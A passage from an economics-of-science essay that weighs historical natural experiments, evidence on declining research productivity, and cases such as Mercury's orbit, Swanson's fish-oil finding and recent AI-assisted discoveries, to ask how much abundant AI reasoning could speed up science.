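Jones had to estimate the strength of bottlenecks from teams of co-authors, because nobody can take the scientists away from one group of universities and the laboratories away from another to see which group suffers more. Something close to this happened in Germany and Austria between 1933 and 1945. Economists use the term "natural experiment" for a historical event like this, which changes one thing research depends on and leaves the others mostly unchanged.

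### Dismissals and bombs

Two months after the Nazis took power in 1933, they began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and later did the same in Austria. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, among them Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Losses ranged from nobody in some departments to many people in others. About ten years later, Allied bombers destroyed buildings at some universities but none at others.

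In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared science departments that had lost scientists with departments that had not, and bombed departments with undamaged ones. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities cut it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how far departments typically are from the average. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the middle would drop to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and the 48th after losing the facilities.

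Losing scientists also did longer-lasting damage than bombing. In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), Waldinger reports that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the departments that had lost people were still behind almost fifty years after the dismissals. The damage was much greater when the dismissed scientist was a star. Waldinger's explanation is that eminent scientists attract other good ones. A university could fill Born's chair, but physicists who had hoped to work with him would look elsewhere.

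This is the best historical evidence that people matter more than equipment, but it has several weaknesses. One is that it compares equal percentage losses of staff and buildings. An organisation that spends most of its money on staff, and has divided the money sensibly, should suffer more from losing a tenth of its staff than a tenth of its buildings. If two thirds of research spending goes on staff, as in the modern figures Jones uses, losing the staff should do about twice as much damage, whereas Waldinger found that it did four times as much.

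Another caveat is that some of the bombs must have destroyed lecture halls and offices, which matter less to research than scientific instruments do. Waldinger cautions that science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so it is not clear how far his results apply today.

The study also compares departments, so it cannot show how much science as a whole lost. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, and other countries gained part of what Germany lost. In a separate study of chemists, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the refugees' fields.

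### What a dismissed scientist takes away

Waldinger's result is also hard to use for forecasting the effect of AI, because it measures the combined value of everything a university loses when it dismisses a scientist. When a chemist is dismissed, the university loses her intelligence, her laboratory skills, the students she would have trained and her contacts at other institutions. An AI system can supply the intelligence and perhaps some of the teaching.

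A scientist who was 35 in 1933 would have been over 80 by the end of Waldinger's study, so nearly all of the dismissed scientists would have retired long before then. What was still missing by that time was more likely the people those scientists would have hired and taught, since the departments could not still have been missing the scientists' own ideas directly.

Waldinger's other papers on the dismissals support the same conclusion. *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers if their department had lost eminent professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that scientists who kept their posts became less productive when good colleagues in their department left. If having good colleagues nearby did little for a scientist's own research, the lasting harm from the dismissals probably came through training and recruitment.

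That makes the long-run result a poor guide to what abundant AI would add. Universities compete for a small number of stars, and one that loses its stars can fall behind for decades. They would not have to compete this way for an AI system that every department can use. The short-run fall of 0.2 standard deviations is more relevant, because at that point the departments had lost the dismissed scientists' own work. But those scientists could run experiments as well as think of them, so even the short-run fall does not measure the loss of ideas alone.

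### Mathematical talent

A study of mathematicians comes closer to isolating the effect of intelligence, since mathematicians need hardly any equipment. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants can score up to 42 points on six problems. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

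The differences were largest at the very top. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This figure is rough because only nine or ten contestants, about 0.2%, won a Fields Medal. But differences in talent mattered even among these contestants, who were all exceptional.

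This is not strictly a natural experiment, because nothing happened to change anyone's talent. A high score may reflect years of practice as well as ability, and a medal may itself create opportunities. To test the second possibility, Agarwal and Gaulé compared students who narrowly won a medal with students who narrowly missed one. In an earlier draft (2018), they concluded that the link between scores and later work reflects talent rather than one success leading to another.

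The study also shows how much talent can go to waste. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematical papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. (Agarwal and Gaule read these percentages directly from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large gaps. The exact figure for papers is nearer 29%.) Contestants from low-income countries were also only about half as likely to take a doctorate at a leading department. If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as equally talented ones from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers. Some contestants from poorer countries may have preferred better-paid work, and others may have trained harder for the contest, so their scores overstate their ability. But the most likely explanation is that talented mathematicians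 also need a good university, even though their subject needs no laboratory.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many excellent Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, which provided a test of adding talent to a field. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics then published less. University posts and journal space were limited, and the newcomers took some of both. An AI system would not need a university post, but people would still have to find time to read its proofs.

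### Laboratory disasters

The quick recovery of Waldinger's bombed departments suggests that equipment is easy to replace. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by following individual scientists. Baruffaldi and Gaessler collected 102 accidents, natural disasters and crimes that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012, leaving out any that killed or injured scientists. They matched the heads of 244 damaged laboratories with 244 scientists elsewhere who worked in the same field, were at a similar career stage and had published about as much.

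The two groups had published at the same rate before the disasters. Afterwards, the heads of the damaged laboratories published 16% fewer papers, or about 0.6 fewer a year. Their output weighted by journal standing fell by 18%. Twenty years later, their output still showed no sign of recovering. Laboratories with less than $100,000 of damage were hardly affected.

Whether scientists could buy replacements for what they had lost mattered most. In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories doing cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace. Scientists who lost only equipment and materials that were for sale published less for two years at most, while those who lost things they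 had made themselves usually never caught up.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain this with a simple model. A scientist divides her time between making specialised equipment and using it to produce results. The rate at which she builds up specialised equipment is

dK/dt = i × G

where K is her stock of specialised equipment, i is the share of her time she spends making more, and G is her stock of ordinary equipment, which loses value as it ages. A young scientist spends her first years building and then mostly produces results. If a fire destroys K in the middle of her career, she has to go back to building with an older G and fewer years left to benefit. It is then not worth rebuilding everything she had.

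The model also predicts that some scientists will recover by switching topics. A scientist may stay with a topic that is no longer productive because she already has the equipment for it, and a fire removes that reason to stay. The data fit this prediction. Among scientists who lost equipment they had built, those with older laboratories moved furthest into new topics, and only they recovered. Scientists in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive than before, presumably because the replacements were better.

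These results are compatible with Waldinger's, because a department can rebuild, buy modern equipment and hire new people, but one scientist cannot get 14 years back. However, the losses Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied were not randomly assigned. Most laboratories that lost self-made equipment also lost bought equipment, and their damage tended to be more expensive. Heads of older laboratories are also usually more senior and have more money and collaborators to help them recover. And as with the dismissals, someone else may have made the discoveries that the affected scientists missed.

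The Santa Cruz strains were physical objects, but their value came from 14 years of a laboratory's work, so they don't fit neatly under either equipment or people. An AI system could have shortened that work a great deal if most of the time went on deciding what to try next, but not if most of it went on waiting for organisms to grow. Baruffaldi and Gaessler have no data on how the scientists divided those years.

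In 1989, another fire, at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, killed about 400,000 mice. The laboratory ran the world's largest mouse-breeding facility, and the fire left researchers across North America short of mice. Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020), in *Fire and Mice*, identified which scientists depended on which strains and found that the shortage mattered most to those who had no other strain they could use. Like the scientists with old laboratories, those affected moved towards topics new to them.

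### A new machine near Oxford

Gaining equipment is not the exact reverse of losing it, so it helps to look at places that gained some. The Diamond Light Source, which opened near Oxford in January 2007 and cost about £380 million, is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays for studying molecules and materials. The government first planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, next to the synchrotron it would replace, but chose the Oxford site in 2000 after a long public argument.

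Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used Daresbury to estimate what would have happened near Oxford without the new machine, Diamond. In a summary for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, they report that Diamond led scientists within 25 kilometres to publish about 11% more articles between 2000 and 2010. Output rose even in related research that did not use the machine. The increase came mainly from having more scientists in the area, most of them new to research there rather than arrivals from elsewhere in the country. Individual scientists did not become much more productive.

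The finding suggests that people and equipment are complements, since the machine was useful largely because it drew in more people. But the finding doesn't show how much Diamond sped up science. Any British academic could apply to use the machine free of charge, so its benefits to scientists in Manchester would make the measured difference smaller. The closure of Daresbury's old synchrotron in August 2008 may have made the difference larger. Some users told Helmers and Overman that without Diamond they would have gone to a similar machine abroad, while others said they could not have pursued their line of research at all.

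### Cheaper tools and shared materials

Equipment can also suddenly get cheaper. In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a games accessory that tracks a player's movements. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to an ordinary computer, giving researchers a motion sensor for a small fraction of the previous price. Florenta Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that teams then had less need for specialists in motion sensing. Specialists from other areas joined motion-sensing research, usually by working with generalists, who knew a little about many subjects.

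In this case, a cheap tool partly replaced expertise. This is consistent with Jones's view that research tasks are complements, because the Kinect took over part of a task that experts used to do, which is how his model allows for large gains. But Teodoridis studied who worked with whom, so we can't tell from the study how much faster the teams made discoveries.

Often the material already exists, but most scientists can't get it. In the late 1990s, the NIH reached agreements with the chemical company DuPont that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues found in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016) that more newcomers then began to work with the mice and that research branched out in more directions. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan found a similar effect after the American government made images from its Landsat satellites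 cheaper and easier to share. Scientists published more and better work with the images, and those in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities gained most.

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological collections, which store cells and microbes, verify their identity, and send them to any qualified laboratory. To avoid the bias from collections seeking out important materials, Furman and Stern looked at materials that moved into a large public collection for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Other researchers cited the papers about these materials more often after the move.

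In all three cases, the mice, pictures or cells already existed, but prices, licences and the trouble of getting hold of them held other scientists back. This supports the view that institutions are the limit as much as the view that equipment is. Citations and publications can also rise when a material becomes popular, even if the field would have advanced as quickly with a different one.

### Cut off from other people's results

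Scientists also depend on one another's findings, and the First World War cut many of them off. Journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and for several years after the war, scientists on the winning side kept Germans and Austrians out of international conferences. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home.

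After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in the best journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. They also introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, and it was largest among the most productive scientists.

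The war also disrupted research in other ways, such as by drawing scientists into military work, and the comparison removes these effects only if they were similar in both groups. If they were, the result suggests that very able people cannot easily work out for themselves what the best scientists elsewhere have discovered. AI systems that have read the literature should help with this, as with the problem Mokyr describes, but they should help least with results that companies or governments keep secret, as the warring countries did.

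### Small losses and large gains

Most of these studies measure the effect of losing or gaining a modest amount of something, while forecasters want to know what would happen if thinking became enormously more abundant. Jones's averages show why such studies are little help with that question. In the earlier example of two equally important tasks, a 10% fall in the output of one reduces overall progress by 5.0% if θ is 1, by 5.3% if it is −1, and by 5.5% if it is −3. No historical study is precise enough to distinguish between these. Even if the output of that task halved, the fall in overall progress would range only from 25% to 39%.

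Over the same range of θ, a hundredfold rise in that task's output made progress 1.26 to 50.5 times faster. The harm German departments suffered from losing a tenth of their scientists is therefore compatible with almost any forecast of how much millions of AI scientists would add.

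## Why more researchers have not brought faster progress

The United States puts about twenty times as much into research as it did in the 1930s, measured by how many researchers the money could hire, but its economy's productivity grows more slowly than it did then. Anyone who expects millions of AI researchers to speed up science has to explain why adding so many human researchers did not.

### Counting researchers against results

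Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). (Benjamin Jones, who built the model of bottlenecks, is a different researcher.) They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a later generation needs 200 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

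Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their conclusion, gives these figures from their work:

| Field | Measure of progress | Rate of progress | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors on a chip | Steady: doubles about every two years | 18 times, 1971–2014 |
| Major American crops | Yield | Steady: about 1.5% a year | 6 to 24 times, 1969–2009 |
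| The whole US economy | Output from given amounts of labour and capital | Slower than before | About 20 times since the 1930s |

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per clinical trial or paper about a disease fell in the long run. But Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, notes that returns held steady or rose during some periods, mostly before 1990. Wheat and cotton yields also kept growing for long stretches without more research. Other economists have found falling research productivity among German and Chinese companies, and mixed results across Japanese industries.

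One objection is that researchers now pursue other goals. A plant breeder may work on drought resistance, which adds nothing to yields in a wet year. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it explains much. Research on maize has grown 6- to 20-fold, so research productivity could have stayed the same only if the share aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%.

A weakness that matters more for AI is how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. They divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers a budget could hire if all of it went on salaries. But laboratories also buy equipment, so the eighteenfold growth in the chip industry was in total effort, and we can't tell from that figure how much of the effort was thinking.

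### The growth equation

Economists often describe the effect of effort on progress with an equation:

new knowledge per year = effort^λ × knowledge^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the output of new knowledge changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice as much. It is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. In Price's model of blindfolded people reaching for apples, doubling the number of people yielded only 37% more apples, a λ of about 0.45.

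The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries help if φ is above zero, and mostly leave harder problems if it is below zero. If φ is zero, the same effort adds the same amount of knowledge every year. Clancy's example is a group of cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have ten, but 1% when they have a hundred.

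Constant research effort produces a constant growth rate only if φ is 1. If φ is below 1, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^((1−φ)/λ) every time knowledge doubles to maintain that rate. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while effort grew 18 times, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. This makes φ about 0.8 if λ is 1, or about 0.9 if λ is 0.45.

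Both values are well above zero, so earlier knowledge helped chip designers a great deal. Density rose by a factor of roughly three million while research effort rose by a factor of 18, and each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. Chips became harder to improve only in the sense that each further percentage point of growth took more effort. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentages should be the benchmark. Clancy answers that people have become used to steady percentage growth, and that sustaining it takes more and more effort.

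The economy as a whole has a much lower φ than the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate. It can't keep doubling the number of human researchers indefinitely. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that growth could slow markedly, because it has depended for decades on rising education and on moving a larger share of workers into research. He thinks society could offset this by finding the talented people whom poverty and discrimination have kept out of research, and by using AI to assist or replace researchers. But when φ is below 1, a one-time increase in the supply of researchers raises the growth rate only temporarily.

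### Eroom's law

Drug development has an even worse record. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950 (summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell put the total fall at roughly a hundredfold after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, several laboratory methods improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved faster.

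Scannell and his colleagues suggested four main causes. New drugs have to be better than the old ones, which are often good and cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tended to add staff and money without asking whether they helped. They also put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, a method that became very cheap but was a poor guide to what would work in a patient. AI could repeat this last mistake, since a system that proposes molecules faster may also expand a step that was already cheap.

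The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that companies had been getting more new drugs per dollar since then. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Spending also grew, though, and drugs per dollar remain far below their 1950s level. Genetic studies probably helped by giving companies better evidence about which proteins drugs should act on. Companies also turned to rare diseases and cancers, for which regulators often accept smaller trials, so part of the improvement may reflect easier targets rather than better research.

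### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Bloom and colleagues measured the results of research. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure the discoveries themselves, using 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They gave each paper and patent a score, the CD index, based on whether later authors still cite the work it built on.

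Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references or both within five years. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means the new paper entirely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means every paper that cites it also cites them. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which built on an established theorem to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22.

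Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by 92% to 100%, depending on the field, from 1945 to 2010. The average score for patents fell by about 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same even though scientists published far more, so the extra papers seemed to add few breakthroughs.

A year later, Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that most of this decline came from incomplete records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Such records are more common for older papers. If every complete record scored 0, every incomplete one scored 1, and the share of incomplete records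 fell from 30% to zero, the average score would fall from 0.3 to 0 without any change in science.

A bug in the plotting software omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 from Park and colleagues' charts, although their averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

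Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder pointed out that the patent data omit citations to patents from before 1976, which makes patents from the early 1980s look more original than they were. Alexander Petersen and his colleagues argued that scores fall simply because authors now list more references. Park, Leahey and Funk replied to Holst and colleagues in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains without the suspect records, and that the open database used for part of the criticism has nearly three times as many suspect records as their own database.

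The two sides are partly answering different questions, since with millions of papers a decline can be statistically significant even if it is tiny. The reported decline of 92% to 100% in disruptiveness now looks very doubtful, but a smaller one may be real. The steady number of highly disruptive papers is also uncertain, because papers with incomplete records get the highest possible disruptiveness score. Park and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on citations, such as a fall in the variety of words in titles. But variety tends to fall as a collection grows, because new titles increasingly repeat words that earlier ones used.

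### If the measures mislead

The trouble with the CD index makes it more plausible that the whole slowdown is a measurement error. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument about the economy in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed American companies' patents over 45 years and found that the number of patents companies got for a given amount of research rose, while companies' growth after allowing for their patents fell.

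Asterisk gives figures from a 2025 draft of the study. The average company produced 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of any increase. Companies might have been patenting smaller ideas, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Companies produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Asterisk concludes that companies are still producing ideas, but that those with the best ones no longer win enough customers from their rivals.

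Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas too. American courts became friendlier to patent holders in the 1980s, which gave companies a reason to patent more of what they invented. Weak competition also can't explain the results for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on which company leads the market.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the historical record gives less reason to fear that AI researchers will run out of ideas. But AI would do little for living standards unless companies got better at using inventions. New phone apps multiplied without attracting more ratings than before, which is a small example of the same problem.

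### If institutions have decayed

Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* suggests that people may have become worse at finding ideas. In Advanced Science News' *With fewer disruptive studies, is science becoming an echo chamber?*, Erin Leahey, who co-wrote the study of disruptiveness, said that administrative duties probably keep academics from reading widely. She said she feels lazy when she sits down with a book, even though reading is her job.

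AI could give academics some of that time back, but it could not make universities reward them for using the time well. Decaying institutions and bad rules may have slowed academic science a good deal, but they are a poor explanation for what happened in the chip industry. Intel and its competitors did not have to wait for grant committees, and they lost customers if they fell behind, yet they still needed 18 times the effort.

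### If each researcher has more to learn

Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and if they specialise they need larger teams. He found that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, changing fields less often and working in larger teams. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

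Starting research later probably slows progress less than specialisation does. A scientist who works from 30 to 65 has a 35-year career, and starting eight years earlier would lengthen it by only 23%. Specialisation can slow progress because a chemist who could solve a problem in immunology may never hear of it, and two specialists who do work together have to spend time explaining their subjects to each other.

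Abundant AI labour should help most here. A system that has learned both chemistry and immunology would not need a colleague to explain either, and its copies would need no training. It could also teach people, or tell them which parts of a subject they can skip. It would still lack any knowledge that scientists have never written down, such as the details missing from the cancer papers.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of the fall in research productivity happened because the average researcher became less able. When research was a small profession, it attracted mainly people with an unusual gift for it, but as it grew it had to recruit less gifted people. They infer this from a model and from the distribution of earnings, an indirect measure of scientific ability. If they are right, adding a million copies of an excellent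 AI researcher would do more than adding a million people did, because every copy would be equally able.

### If the remaining problems are harder

The explanation suggested by Bloom and colleagues' title is that people tend to make the easier discoveries first. Park and colleagues doubted this because disruptiveness fell at similar rates in every field, and all fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. That objection is much weaker if the declines were similar because the databases had similar gaps in every field.

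How much AI could help with harder problems depends on why they are hard. If a mathematician needs a longer chain of reasoning than her predecessors did, AI could supply it. But some problems are hard because they need bigger equipment, as in particle physics. Chip companies now build factories that cost more than $10 billion each. Better reasoning may improve the design of such facilities or show that a smaller one would do, but it can't replace them.

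The estimates of φ combine all these causes, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the slowdown each one explains. The estimates understate what AI researchers would achieve to the extent that φ is low because people take decades to train, or because the profession had to recruit less able people. But they may overstate it to the extent that φ is low because experiments keep getting bigger, since the budgets Bloom and colleagues measured paid for equipment as well as people, and AI labour would add only the thinking.

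## Whether reasoning can stand in for experiments

If AI adds only thinking, its value to science depends on how often thinking can replace an experiment. An observation helps a scientist by ruling out hypotheses that predicted something else. Suppose hospital records show that patients recovered after taking two drugs, and that nobody took one without the other. However cleverly a doctor analyses these records, she cannot work out from them which drug cured the patients. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows why:

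odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If two hypotheses make the data equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them do not change. A perfect reasoner would extract all the information the data contain about a question, but no more.

Both sides of the debate can accept this, but they disagree about how much existing evidence humans leave unused. Perhaps ten patients did take only the first drug and recovered, and nobody noticed. If each recovery is twice as likely when that drug is the one that works, the ten recoveries together multiply the odds in its favour by about a thousand. Someone who found those patients would have much less need for a new trial.

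Thinking can also replace an experiment when the result follows from laws that scientists already know, because someone can then calculate it.

### Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think better reasoners would need far fewer experiments, use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a case study. Mercury follows an oval path around the Sun, and the point where it comes closest shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift. By 1882 astronomers knew that about 43 arcseconds per century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein worked out from his new theory that each orbit should add a shift, in radians, of

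6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e describes how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. The planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein could not have adjusted any number in the formula to make it fit.

Many physicists still wanted to see general relativity predict something new. Einstein had calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's gravity gives when applied to light. Two British teams photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun on 29 May 1919 and found roughly that amount. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that waiting for the eclipse held up no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already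 confirmed the theory. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves from hindsight and from colleagues who tailor their theories to known results.

They are probably right about this case. Mercury was arguably the better evidence, since the eclipse measurements were rough. The astronomers relied on two measurements, 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds. A third set of photographs gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but they gave it little weight because the instrument had lost focus.

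But Einstein's reasoning also led him to a wrong prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the test took eight years, which is correct only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction from an unfinished version of the theory. It was half the right size. A German team travelled to Crimea to test it during an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained the team's members. Good photographs of the eclipse would have contradicted his prediction.

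Einstein corrected the prediction without any new measurements, but he relied on existing observations of Mercury. A 1913 version of his theory gave a shift in Mercury's orbit of only 18 arcseconds per century, which was too small and was one of his reasons for abandoning that version. Old data took the place of a new experiment, and he needed them because his reasoning alone had led him to a wrong theory.

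Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites. That is true, but in 1915 someone would first have had to develop rockets and accurate enough clocks, which took far longer than waiting for an eclipse.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the problem with Mercury's orbit in 1859, when he was already famous for solving a similar one. Uranus had been drifting from its calculated path, and Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846, pointed a telescope at the predicted position that night and found Neptune within one degree of it.

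Le Verrier explained Mercury's motion in the same way, suggesting that a planet or a swarm of smaller bodies circled even closer to the Sun. A country doctor soon told him he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted this as the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for about fifty years, but by 1908 photographs taken during several eclipses had shown nothing large enough to account for Mercury's motion.

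Le Verrier used the same law and much the same reasoning both times, and people could tell which answer was right only by looking at the sky. A more careful reasoner might have been less sure of Vulcan, since a single planet heavy enough to move Mercury should have been visible during earlier eclipses. Le Verrier recognised this problem and so considered a swarm of smaller bodies, which nothing known in 1859 ruled out.

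The other possibility was that Newton's law was slightly wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit could be explained if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. Within ten years Ernest Brown had ruled this out by comparing a better calculation of the Moon's path with existing observations. He needed no new instrument, whereas astronomers could not test the swarm idea until they had the photographs.

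### Fish oil and borrowed tails

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did the best-known search for unused knowledge in published papers. In 1986 he noticed that papers on Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, often described thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Hardly anyone had connected the two subjects, so Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

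In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and his colleagues published a test in which they gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks and cooled their hands in water. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. A gap this large would appear about one time in eight even if fish oil did nothing. The patients on fish oil also withstood the cold for longer, which strengthens the case a little. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve, and doctors still do not regard fish oil as an established treatment. Swanson had found a plausible idea by reading, but whether it works in patients remains uncertain.

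The answer that Google's Co-Scientist gave José Penadés at Imperial College London is a modern version of this. Penadés wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. The system's top suggestion was that the pieces of DNA take tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts, which matched his team's unpublished finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

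However, Co-Scientist had received some of the team's earlier work. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that this included a 2023 paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to realise that the DNA could use tails from viruses that infect different species. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

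Taking that step was still useful, because the team had not done so straight away, but the step was much smaller than a decade's work. The 2023 paper came from the team's own experiments, and without it the system would have had far less information to work from.

### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery from a much larger search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its AI model Claude made the find with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the copies found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic thinks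 this would take an expert weeks or months. One copy found such a gene in some viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene of unknown purpose and a row of short DNA repeats. The repeats resembled those of CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing.

Some of the data had been public for years. *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (Infobae, 2026) reports that biologists published the genome of one of these viruses in September 2021. They identified the enzyme but did not describe the repeats, which Claude noticed by reading the raw DNA.

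Anthropic then tested seven of its models on the same sequences. When the question included the DNA, the four best models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When they had to read the DNA from files and could use analysis software, one model's success rate fell to 32%. In 39% of its attempts, it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to include two repeats. So AI systems can also fail to use information they have, and giving them more tools does not always help.

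Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, soon said that his group had been studying the same genes in the same viruses for four years. According to his timeline in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says Claude found those data by itself.

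Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude could also open some of his project files and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations.

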